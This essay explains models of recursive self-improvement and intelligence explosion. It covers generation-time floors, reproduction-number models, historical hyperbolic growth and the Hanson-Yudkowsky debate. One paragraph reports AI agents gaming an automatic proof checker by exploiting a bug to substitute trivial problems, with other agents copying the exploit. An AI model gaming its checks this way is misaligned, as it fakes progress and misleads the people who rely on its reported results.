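Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion with an equation in which research effort depends on capability at an earlier time. With their illustrative values and no delay, A goes to infinity in about 17 months. Any fixed delay removes the asymptote and leaves doubly exponential growth, in which the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by the return to research once per delay. With their return of about 1.39 and a delay of six months, the number of digits in A would grow by about 39% every six months.

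### A floor of three months

Suppose each trip around the loop doubles algorithmic efficiency, the first trip takes 12 months, and each later trip takes 20% less time than the one before. Infinitely many trips would then take 12/(1 − 0.8), or 60 months, so efficiency reaches infinity at month 60. Now suppose that no trip can take less than three months, perhaps because training and testing a new model takes at least that long.

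| Month | Every loop takes 12 months | Loops shorten to 3 months | Loops shorten without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 36 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 48 | 16 | 128 | 128 |
| 54 | 16 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 59 | 16 | 1,024 | 262,144 |
| 60 | 32 | 2,048 | infinite |
| 72 | 64 | 32,768 | – |
| 84 | 128 | 524,288 | – |

The floor makes no difference for the first 47 months, during which efficiency rises 128-fold. After that, efficiency doubles every three months, which is exponential growth of 16-fold a year. At month 60, when efficiency would become infinite in the model without a floor, it is about 2,000 times its starting level.

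A similar check helps show where a smooth hyperbola stops being reliable. In the earlier case with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, the first doubling takes about seven months and the asymptote comes after about 55 months. If improvements take three months to feed back into research, the predicted doubling time falls to that same three months after about six doublings, around month 31. After roughly that point, the equation compounds gains before they have fed back into research.

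### Loops of seconds, months and decades

AI research contains many feedback loops, which take very different amounts of time. An AI agent can take seconds to rewrite its own scaffold, the software that supplies a model's tools and instructions. Improving pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, takes months. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, would take decades.

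Ord argues that a minimum loop time still constrains growth even though some loops take only seconds, because these fast loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI system better at research. An agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold will probably make some gains and then stall, unless the model inside also changes. He expects AI to shorten the slower loops substantially, but thinks each will still include some step that needs a minimum amount of time.

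This part of the case is a judgement that does not follow from the theorem. The theorem describes one loop with one generation time, but a laboratory runs many loops at once and can use a small improvement from one before another has finished. If AI systems found a way to improve models continually without retraining them, most of the gain could come from a loop that takes days instead of months. The loop would still take some minimum time, so growth would not reach a vertical asymptote, but the machine-speed exponential would be much steeper.

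Genewein and colleagues give physical reasons to expect slow loops to persist. Researchers working at machine speed would still have to wait for experiments, which would keep getting larger. An AI system may quickly propose a new physical law or biological mechanism, but testing still has to wait for chemical reactions to run, and nobody can simulate a novel organism precisely enough to skip the experiment. If progress beyond human level depends on forming new concepts from raw observation, improvement could be limited to the pace of empirical science.

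### The phases of an explosion

Combining a floor on generation time with a ceiling on capability produces a curve with four phases, which Ord considers quite plausible:

1. People do all the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls towards machine speed. The growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. If each trip still improves A by the same percentage, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
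4. A approaches its ceiling and levels off.

A hyperbola could fit part of the second phase well, for instance while each loop is 10% shorter than the one before. But the growth rate has to stop rising before the third phase, so a hyperbola would fit the beginning of the acceleration better than the end. The phases also depend on the gain per loop. If each loop added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth would become linear once the loops reached their minimum length.

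Growth in the last phase could level off below the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn facts, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. Resources impose a lower limit, since the solar system has only one star and expanding beyond it would be slow. Silicon chips and neural networks may also have limits far below those of the best possible hardware and algorithms. Training data may lack knowledge that people have never written down. A weakness in the system that began the ascent could stall it even earlier. Ord concludes that two explosions could end at different levels, and that forecasters should not treat whatever emerges from one as all-knowing or perfectly rational.

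A physical limit on inputs does not necessarily limit capability. Jafari and colleagues use a data centre's power supply, cooling, memory and bandwidth to calculate the maximum rate at which it can process information. For power, they start from Landauer's principle, which sets the least energy needed to erase one bit. Whichever resource runs out first sets the limit. But a capped processing rate rules out an asymptote only if the capability gained per unit of processing rises no faster than roughly in proportion to capability. If each computation becomes more productive quickly enough, the smooth model still reaches a vertical asymptote on a fixed power supply, as the model of a software-only explosion does on a fixed stock of chips. A limit on power is therefore weaker evidence against an asymptote than a minimum generation time.

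### Frictions before the ceiling

Genewein and colleagues regard sustained hyperbolic growth as a strong assumption, but do not know where frictions would start to turn the curve into an S-curve. Of the frictions they list, experiments and chip manufacturing set a minimum time for each generation. A shortage of good training data, or a fundamental flaw in the approach of pretraining neural networks, would lower the level at which the curve flattens. The growing need for money and energy could exceed supply, and governments could deliberately slow progress.

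Improving the wrong thing can also slow a self-improvement loop. Choosing a better successor requires a test, and existing tests quickly become less useful as AI systems improve. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, although some protested and tried to alert the organisers. A self-improvement loop with such a checker would record rising scores while its real progress stopped. People can check results more carefully, but then each cycle of the loop takes longer. If people can no longer judge the work at all, the loop may stall.

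The authors are less worried about research getting harder. They estimate that the effective supply of AI computing, including gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. A little over a year's growth could therefore supply 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost, enough to offset the fall in the productivity of chip research that Thorstad cites. They acknowledge that this reply covers only the thinking part of research, and it is also open to Trammell's objection about parallel work.

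### Amplification that starts and then stops

Burtsev models a loop whose strength changes as capability rises. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where it is the number of new infections each infection causes. For AI research it is

R = χa/σ

where a is how much a gain in AI capability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way, χ is the fraction of that effect that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. When R is below 1, the effect dies away.

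Generation time also limits the pace here. An extra gain cannot grow by more than a factor of R per development cycle, however much money and computing a laboratory adds. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the gain can grow at most fourfold a year.

R can also rise above 1 and fall back. Early on, R rises because AI systems become more useful and more of their work survives the pipeline. As capability nears the limit of the current research approach, σ grows without bound and R falls towards zero. A new architecture or scientific insight could raise that limit and start another episode. The levelling-off in Ord's last phase might then be a pause before a further explosion.

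Burtsev ran the model with a fixed limit, a six-month delay and several strengths of feedback. He placed human-level AI halfway to the limit and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level, four-fifths of the way.

| Strength of feedback (a) | Highest R | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
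| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

None of these curves has a vertical asymptote, and all of them approach the same limit. Yet the time between human-level AI and superintelligence falls from 72 years to less than six months. Crossing R = 1 can also produce only a mild surge. This happens with a = 3, where R is above 1 only between about 11% and 30% of the way to the limit, well before human-level AI. Superintelligence still arrives 71 years sooner than it would without feedback.

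These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 24-year figure is loosely based on expert surveys, but nobody has measured a, χ or σ. The 72-year gap results from an assumption that progress without feedback slows sharply near the limit, so part of the compression is built into the comparison.

Limited physical resources can undo much of this speed-up. Burtsev also considers a case in which superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as human-level AI, while the supply grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year. If the supply is eight times what human-level AI needs when human-level AI arrives, it must still grow 12.5-fold, which takes about ten years. In the table's fastest scenario, this would lengthen the wait from less than six months to a decade. But the supply has recently grown much faster. Growth in spending and in computing per dollar would together multiply it by about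 3.75 a year, which would make the wait about two years.

### How much does it matter if growth is never infinite?

Ord says that the absence of an asymptote would not make recursive self-improvement safe, since even a constant tenfold speed-up could leave safety researchers and governments too little time to respond. Such a speed-up could also turn a rival's delay of a few months into a very large gap in capability.

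The length of the floor matters much more than its existence. In the worked example, efficiency would reach a million times its starting level just before month 60 if loops could shorten without limit. A one-month floor delays this by less than five months, a three-month floor by a little over two years, and a six-month floor by six years. The hyperbola is therefore a fair approximation for planning if the floor is one month, but badly misleading if it is six.

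The distinction between the two kinds of growth also depends on what would happen after infinitely many loops, and only finitely many will ever occur. No measurement over a limited period can settle which kind is happening, because the elasticity may change afterwards. Suppose some measure of AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the monthly growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would be about 80 million times its starting value after two years but would never reach an asymptote. Many readers of the economic models would nonetheless infer a hyperbola from the first three months. The choice of scale can also create an asymptote. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite if it stops making them.

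Generation times are easier to observe than the long-run behaviour of a growth curve. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report theirs, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. If the generation time has fallen from twelve months to six and then to three, it could still be falling. If it then stays at three months while each generation brings the same percentage gain, growth is no longer super-exponential, even though capability may be growing faster than ever.

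## Did human history grow hyperbolically, and what drove it?

Human history is the longest record on which anyone can test these models. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%, and it went to infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years.

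The paper's full title gives an exact date, Friday 13 November 2026. No fit could be that precise, and 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday. The University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula tongue-in-cheek. The reasoning behind it was more serious, and economists later arrived at almost the same equation.

### The doomsday equation

Competition for food usually slows the growth of an animal population as it gets larger. Von Foerster and colleagues thought people might differ because they can communicate. People who communicate can form coalitions, and a larger coalition may protect its members better and improve their living conditions. The authors therefore supposed that the yearly surplus of births over deaths, per person, rises with the population N:

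dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

Fitting the data gives k = 0.99, so the growth exponent is just over 2, almost the same as in the first worked example. Population at any date is roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left until the asymptote.

| Mid-year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2024 | 76 | 8.2 |

The actual figures up to 1990 come from Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*. The last, about 8.3 billion as the date approached, is a United Nations figure reported in Head Topics' news article *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

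The growth rate of world population began to fall about 25 years before population dropped below the hyperbolic formula's predictions, so the population level alone would not have revealed the slowdown. The growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). But population had been above the formula's predictions, and it fell below them only from about 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday* (2026), which adds that the formula was more accurate than many demographers' projections during the 1970s and 1980s.

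The fit failed because people had fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a cut of about that size, which they thought would need some deliberate control mechanism, such as heavy taxes on large families. Kremer's model explains why birth rates might fall without such a mechanism.

### Kremer's loop of people and ideas

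The economist Michael Kremer derived the hyperbola from two assumptions, one about food and one about ideas. Let A be the level of technology. With a fixed amount of land, total output is

Y = A × N^α

where α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is then A × N^(α−1).

The first assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. Population grows when income is above a subsistence level and shrinks when income is below it, so over time income stays at that level and better technology leads to a larger population. For income to stay constant, population N must grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology A. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

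The second assumption is that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and that everyone else can use the invention once it exists. Twice as many people then produce twice as many ideas, so the growth rate of A is gN, where g is research productivity per person. Putting the two together gives

growth rate of N = gN/(1−α)

or dN/dt = [g/(1−α)] × N². This is von Foerster's equation with k = 1.

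Kremer also considers the more general research equation proposed by Jones. In the notation used earlier, where λ allows for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find, the growth exponent of population becomes

p = 1 + λ − (1−α)β

For AI software on fixed chips, the exponent was 1 + λ − β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, that is 0.9, so the growth rate falls over time. The same values in Kremer's farming world, with α at two-thirds, give 1.3, which is hyperbolic. The difference arises because 1% better technology fed 3% more potential inventors, whereas 1% better algorithms let the same chips run only 1% more AI researchers. Hyperbolic growth in the past is therefore weaker evidence for a software-only explosion than it first appears.

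Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates going back a million years. Each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher, and population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. That share fell to 62% when he gave longer periods more weight to allow for the uneven spacing of the data. Three other sets of estimates also showed growth rising with population.

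He then looked for regions that could not share ideas. Rising seas at the end of the ice age, around 10,000 BC, cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If population drives technology, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

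If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the four inhabited regions would have had a 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order. That is suggestive, but four regions are a small sample, and their land also differed in quality. Kremer's equation predicts the regions' order better than their population densities. After he set its one free parameter to match the Old World's population density in 1500, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimated 0.36.

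### Roodman's fit to world output

Population is an imperfect measure of a society's capacity to innovate, so Roodman fitted a model to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series, in 1990 dollars, starts in 10,000 BC with four million people living on about $400 a year each and ends in 2019 at about $74 trillion.

A plague or a burst of invention changes the size of the economy from which all later growth starts, but an ordinary curve fit treats each departure from the curve as a separate error. Roodman therefore used stochastic calculus, which describes quantities that change continuously and partly at random. In his model, the growth rate tends to rise with output, and constant random shocks to output carry forward into later growth. In the discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he puts the elasticity of the growth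 rate with respect to output at about 0.55. This corresponds to a growth exponent of 1.55, with each doubling of output taking about a third less time than the last.

Roodman then simulated 10,000 histories. Starting from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Starting from 10,000 BC, the median is 1527, but in a smaller batch of simulations, one path explodes by 3000 BC and others still haven't by AD 5000. The probability that output never explodes is negligible in both cases. These calculations account for the randomness of history and the imprecision of the fit, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

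One of his own checks suggests that the model is at least partly wrong. He fitted it to the data up to each date, then compared the next figure with the model's simulated paths. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the paths, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. All four figures since 1990 were unusually low. The industrial revolution was therefore more abrupt than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

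The deterministic version of the curve, which reaches infinity in 2047, passes through $500 trillion in 2037. Output would have to grow by about 11% a year from its 2019 level to get there. Between 2000 and 2019 it doubled, growing by less than 4% a year.

Roodman does not expect infinite output. He points out that innovations take time to spread, and such delays rule out an infinity, as in Ord's theorem. When he added natural resources that growth depletes, the model's explosion turned into a collapse. He takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run and could spike or plunge, and he thinks AI is the most plausible route to another acceleration.

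### Hanson's separate eras

A series of constant growth rates, each higher than the last, can also look like continuous acceleration. Hanson's *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) fits two million years of estimated world product with three exponential eras: hunting, farming and industry. Each era multiplied world product by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* estimates that the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years, some 60 times faster than under farming. That implies farming economies doubled about every 900 years.

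Suppose a farming economy with that doubling time contains an industrial sector a thousandth of its size, which doubles every 15 years. At first the whole economy grows by about 0.08% a year. After 150 years the two sectors are about equal, and the whole economy grows by more than 2% a year. Its growth accelerates over those 150 years even though each sector grows at a constant rate.

If growth is hyperbolic, it should keep speeding up, so its steadiness since the early twentieth century is a puzzle. Hanson instead expects steady growth within each era, with the next acceleration coming from some new activity that is still too small to notice. He tentatively suggests that a new era could begin within the next century, with the economy's doubling time measured in days. In a later version of this forecast, in his Overcoming Bias post *Testing My Growth Model*, the economy doubles every month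 or faster after a transition of less than five years.

Hanson's sequence of eras would also have a vertical asymptote if it continued in the same pattern. If output doubles eight times in each era (a 256-fold increase) and each era grows a hundred times faster than the last, each lasts a hundredth as long, so infinitely many eras would fit into a finite time. Roodman observes that, on this pattern, the era after next could arrive within days, with output doubling in seconds. But Hanson has only three eras, and two transitions between them, to extrapolate from.

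### How much can the early figures bear?

Both readings depend on population figures that nobody recorded at the time. Most of Kremer's figures between 10,000 BC and 1900 come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For 4000 BC, Kremer lists 7 million people in his main series and 86.5 million in one of the alternatives. For around AD 1, his sources' estimates range from 133 million to 300 million.

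The data sets are also less independent than they seem. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces how later scholars reused earlier estimates. The economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500. Hanson's main source, DeLong (1998), took population from Kremer and, in one version, estimated early incomes from population growth. Hyperbolic growth in both population and output therefore doesn't count as two independent pieces of evidence.

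The growth rates implied by Kremer's main series show where the evidence for acceleration comes from.

| Period | Population (millions) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 0.004% |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 to 50 | 0.06% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1600 | 265 to 545 | 0.12% |
| 1600–1750 | 545 to 720 | 0.19% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 0.5% |
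| 1850–1950 | 1,200 to 2,516 | 0.7% |
| 1950–1990 | 2,516 to 5,333 | 1.9% |

Growth clearly became much faster over 12,000 years. But between 1000 BC and 1600, population rose elevenfold with no lasting increase in its growth rate, whereas Kremer's simple model predicts that the rate should also have risen about elevenfold. Disasters explain part of the gap, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death held population back between 1200 and 1400. The lack of acceleration in the first millennium is harder to explain. The strongest evidence for a close link between population and growth comes from the last few centuries, when much else was changing as well.

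In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) tested and rejected the claim that the economy's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size until the twentieth century. In his view, Kremer's main regressions show only that the growth rate rose, which was already known. He also collected research based on radiocarbon dating suggesting that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions. Among the alternatives to hyperbolic growth, he thinks the most likely is that growth in each earlier era was irregular but stayed below a rough ceiling.

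Roodman replied that Garfinkel had rejected only the hyperbola with an exponent of 2, though growth with any exponent above 1 reaches infinity in finite time. He also thought Garfinkel had been unfair to Kremer, who had checked whether his regression's errors looked random, as they should if the model is right. An equation that captured only the upward trend would often fail that check. But Roodman accepted that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that those episodes are all in the past. He added that the data are so poor that we may learn little more from sophisticated statistics than from informal argument.

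The historical record rules out a single exponential for all of history, but it doesn't show whether growth followed a noisy hyperbola or a few large steps. Better statistical methods are unlikely to settle this while estimates for some early dates differ by a factor of ten.

### How the loop broke

Kremer's simple model assumes that population adjusts to better technology immediately. His fuller version drops this assumption, and the acceleration eventually causes its own end. Technology improves faster and faster, but people can only have children so quickly, so population eventually falls behind and income per person rises. Higher income at first leads families to have more surviving children, but past a certain point it leads them to have fewer, perhaps because education costs more and parents' time becomes more valuable. Population growth then slows while technology continues to improve.

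Even if families had not become smaller, population could not have followed the hyperbola to 2026. The formula implies growth of about 40% a year in 2024, which is too fast because children take years to grow up and have children of their own. A minimum generation time in AI research would limit growth in the same way.

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Roodman worked, explains the end of accelerating growth by the broken link between output and population. For most of the last 10,000 years, higher output increased the supply of labour, capital and technology together, and a larger supply of all three raised output more than proportionally. In the late nineteenth century, extra output stopped leading to extra people in richer societies. It still increased capital and technology, but those two alone did not bring increasing returns. Income per person in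 the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for about 150 years.

On this account, the slowdown is consistent with the models used to explain hyperbolic growth. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson points out that models in which ideas get harder to find, such as Jones's, do not predict accelerating growth once higher output no longer increases the population. The same models allow super-exponential growth if that link returns.

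AI might restore the link between output and the number of inventors. Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, describes this as turning money into researchers. In Kremer's model, extra output meant more food, more births and so more inventors. If AI systems could do the work of inventors, extra output could buy chips to run more of them, without the twenty-year wait for each new researcher to grow up. In his report, Davidson considers whether this could produce "explosive growth", which he defines as world output growing by more than 30% a year, before 2100.

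The reply depends on AI replacing labour almost completely. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, the economist William Nordhaus focused on how easily information and computing can replace conventional inputs such as labour. If they substitute easily, ever-cheaper computing can make up a growing part of the economy and growth can accelerate; otherwise, the conventional inputs become the bottleneck. He devised several tests of whether the economy was approaching such an acceleration and concluded that a singularity was not near. The tests used data from before the current generation of AI, when computers still needed people for most tasks. They are good evidence that cheap computing alone had not restored the loop, but much weaker evidence about systems that can do research.

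### What was accelerating?

The historical feedback loop ran through a whole population that shared its ideas. Kremer used world totals because fire, iron tools and tame dogs could spread across continents over the periods he studied. In his model, a country's technology does not depend on how many inventors it has at home. Belgium was richer than Zaire because it was better able to use inventions made elsewhere. In Tasmania, a few thousand people with no outside contact lost techniques they had once known. No inventor, workshop or state sustained the acceleration alone, so the historical evidence favours the whole-system view.

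How people were organised may have mattered as much as how many there were. DeLong (2026), in *Econ 210a :: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, estimates that technology improved by less than 3% a century before AD 200 and by 8% a century between 800 and 1600, compared with 2% a year today. He asks whether early growth was slow because there were too few people to think of new ideas, or because ruling elites scorned any innovation not immediately useful for political ends. If the elites were the main obstacle, an explanation based on population alone misses a large part of the cause. Kremer accepts that institutions probably explain most differences between countries and over short periods, but he expects their effects to average out over millennia.

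Kremer's simple model needs very little interaction between people. Each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many others there are, though inventions must spread. Trade, competition and the division of labour play no part in the derivation. However, when Kremer combined the long-run record with modern growth rates, he estimated λ at 1.2, which would mean that doubling the number of people more than doubles the rate of discovery. This may be because people in large groups specialise more and give each other more ideas. But the estimate assumes that the same equation holds for ancient farmers and modern economies, and it uses rounded averages for the modern period.

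A company running a million copies of one AI model could also meet the simple model's requirements, since it would have many researchers and each could use what the others found. We cannot tell from history whether such a company could supply its own inputs, because humanity as a whole had no outside suppliers. It grew its own food, raised its own inventors and made its own tools.

Von Foerster and colleagues came close to combining the two views of what drives hyperbolic growth. They imagined people so closely linked by communication that the whole population acted as a single player in a game against nature. Humanity has never been that unified, but copies of one AI model that share their results instantly might be.

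## Why do some hold that progress comes from the whole system and not from one mind?

Human growth accelerated because a whole population shared its ideas. People have argued since at least late 2008 about whether AI progress must work the same way. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question then in a long series of blog posts, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local jump in capability, in which one AI improves itself over weeks or even hours until it is far ahead of everything else.

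Hanson also expected machine intelligence to transform growth, with the world economy doubling every month to every year. But he thought this would happen as earlier revolutions had, with many people inventing things that others then built on. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with the path from gears to steam engines to railways. The two men therefore disagreed mainly about what would drive the growth.

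### Does one project's advantage compound?

Hanson asked readers to imagine a firm called UberTool pitching to a venture capitalist. UberTool has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to sell almost nothing and keep using its tools to build better tools, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson thought an investor should be hard to convince, because loops of mutually improving tools are common and their gains usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three such loops in history had substantially changed the world's growth rate.

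Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed the public its first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Few teams have had such a head start on such an important technology. Yet the team's tools did not make it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. In the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

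Yudkowsky accepted that Engelbart had failed but thought the feedback loop had been too weak to test his claim. The mouse helped the team work but did not change their brains, whereas an AI could improve the intelligence that does the inventing.

Hanson also listed factors that let the best competitor pull ahead of the rest. A lead grows if early wins bring resources for later ones, if a few crucial choices determine a product's quality, or if the first to reach a resource can seize and defend it. It shrinks if competitors copy each other, share standards or buy supplies from one another. Our form of life seems to have wiped out all others, but the gains from farming and industry were shared much more evenly, which Hanson attributed mainly to information spreading more easily. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of improvement.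 Hanson replied that he did not see why AI systems should gain more from past wins than human teams with tools do.

### Genes that stay put and technology that spreads

Yudkowsky makes his fullest case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he argues that the outcome depends on the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability an AI gains by using what it has to build larger, faster or better-designed minds. Self-improvement stalls if these returns are low and leads to an intelligence explosion if they are very high.

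Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. The reaction was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 new ones without counting the late ones, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky compares this faster reaction to an AI that can improve by rewriting its code or taking over more servers, without waiting for new chip factories.

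His evidence for high returns comes from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving brains does not seem to have become drastically harder. And people invented farming, science and computers even though they couldn't use the gains to improve their own brains. An AI that could improve itself this way should grow much more steeply.

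Hanson reads the same history differently. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, he thinks several modest changes to the brain made language and cultural evolution possible, and that most of the value in any set of tools comes from specific ones. During the debate, Yudkowsky argued that animals without a human kind of brain cannot compete at all. Hanson then imagined people with somewhat better brains living alone in a forest, and thought the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it had inherited so much more knowledge. These claims are compatible, since a suitable brain may be necessary for using culture, and culture may account for most of the progress that follows. Neither claim establishes how large the returns would be for an AI that can both read what people have written and redesign itself, which Yudkowsky presents as an open problem.

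Even high returns need not favour one project. Yudkowsky argues that knowledge crosses borders, which stops the most advanced country from pulling further and further ahead even if knowledge helps produce more knowledge. When he wrote, China was growing by about 8% a year and Australia by about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already learned. Our ancestors did keep pulling ahead of chimpanzees, because genetic improvements could not spread between the species.

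AI improvements would stay within one project, as genes stay within a species, if other projects' systems were too different to use them or if the leaders kept their work secret. They would spread, as technology does, if systems were similar and owners could earn more by selling an improvement than by keeping it. In Yudkowsky's example, Stephen King sells each novel to hundreds of thousands of readers instead of keeping it to himself. Yudkowsky leaned towards a local explosion because he expected very high returns. If a discovery led to superintelligence within five seconds, a rival would be unlikely to make the same discovery in that time.

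### How quickly would discoveries have to leak?

The shape of growth affects how much a lead is worth. Suppose the leader follows the earlier hyperbola that reaches infinity at year 4, and a rival follows the same path six months later.

| Year | Leader | Rival | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 times |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.5 times |
| 3.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 times |
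| 3.9 | 40 | 6.7 | 6 times |
| 3.99 | 400 | 7.8 | 51 times |

If both projects instead grew by 25% every year, a six-month lead would always put the leader about 12% ahead. Under hyperbolic growth, the same six-month lead puts it ahead by a growing percentage. The rival in the table could be copying everything the leader does with a six-month delay. Hanson's conclusion therefore requires discoveries to leak within roughly one of the leader's doubling times, which keep getting shorter.

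A minimum generation time would help the rival. If the leader's doubling time stopped falling at three months and its advances took six months to leak, the rival would remain a quarter as capable as the leader. Whether that is enough to compete depends on what the leader can do with its advantage.

The calculation assumes that the leader creates its own lead. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* adds that a lead compounds in this way only if self-improvement is the fastest way to make progress.

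If a laboratory could gain more by buying chips, hiring people or copying published work than by having its AI improve itself, a rival with money could catch up without matching the leader's self-improvement.

### What the next fifteen years showed

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written when GPT-4 was new, compares the debate's predictions with what had happened since and gives Hanson a slight advantage overall. Yudkowsky had doubted that AI systems would be able to share what they learned or use each other's improvements, because their designs varied so much. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had for most technologies. Most leading systems came to use neural networks, mostly of one type, the transformer, so an improvement in one laboratory could help many others. Yudkowsky had also guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as smart as a person's, but progress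 depended on huge increases in computing power.

Hanson made mistakes too. He thought highly of Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts into a database by hand, and thought computer emulations of human brains were slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to arrive first. Some readers also disputed the verdict on sharing. One pointed out that two language models cannot directly exchange what they have learned, although one can train on the other's outputs, and that developers mostly retrain new systems instead of reusing old ones. Another credited Yudkowsky with expecting very general AI, and Hanson with expecting large projects that need a lot of capital and sell their output to the world.

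That last point counts heavily against UberTool, because its plan depended on keeping its products to itself. But people did nearly all AI research during those years, so the record is good evidence about how human researchers' ideas spread and much weaker evidence about a laboratory whose AI systems make most of the discoveries and can use them before outsiders hear of them.

### The ability of a mind and the ability to get things done

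Part of the dispute is about the word "intelligence". The philosopher Magnus Vinding distinguishes individual cognitive ability, which is roughly what IQ tests try to measure, from the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Sending a spacecraft to the Moon takes a great deal of the ability to achieve goals, and much of that ability comes from machines, materials and organisations. If achieving goals depends mostly on cognitive ability, machines that surpass people in cognition should set off very fast growth, but if cognitive ability is one bottleneck among many, growth should continue roughly on its existing path.

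Vinding thinks progress comes from the whole system, partly because human brains have hardly changed in 20,000 years while technology has changed enormously. On his account, recursive self-improvement has been happening for centuries across the whole collection of tools, as each generation of machines helps people make the next. If combustion engines or telecommunications had vanished in 1950, growth would have stopped until people reinvented them.

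This shows that engines were necessary for growth, but not that they determined its speed. Growth would also have stopped without fresh water, yet extra water would not have made it faster. Brains that stayed the same can't explain why growth changed, but better brains could still make a large difference.

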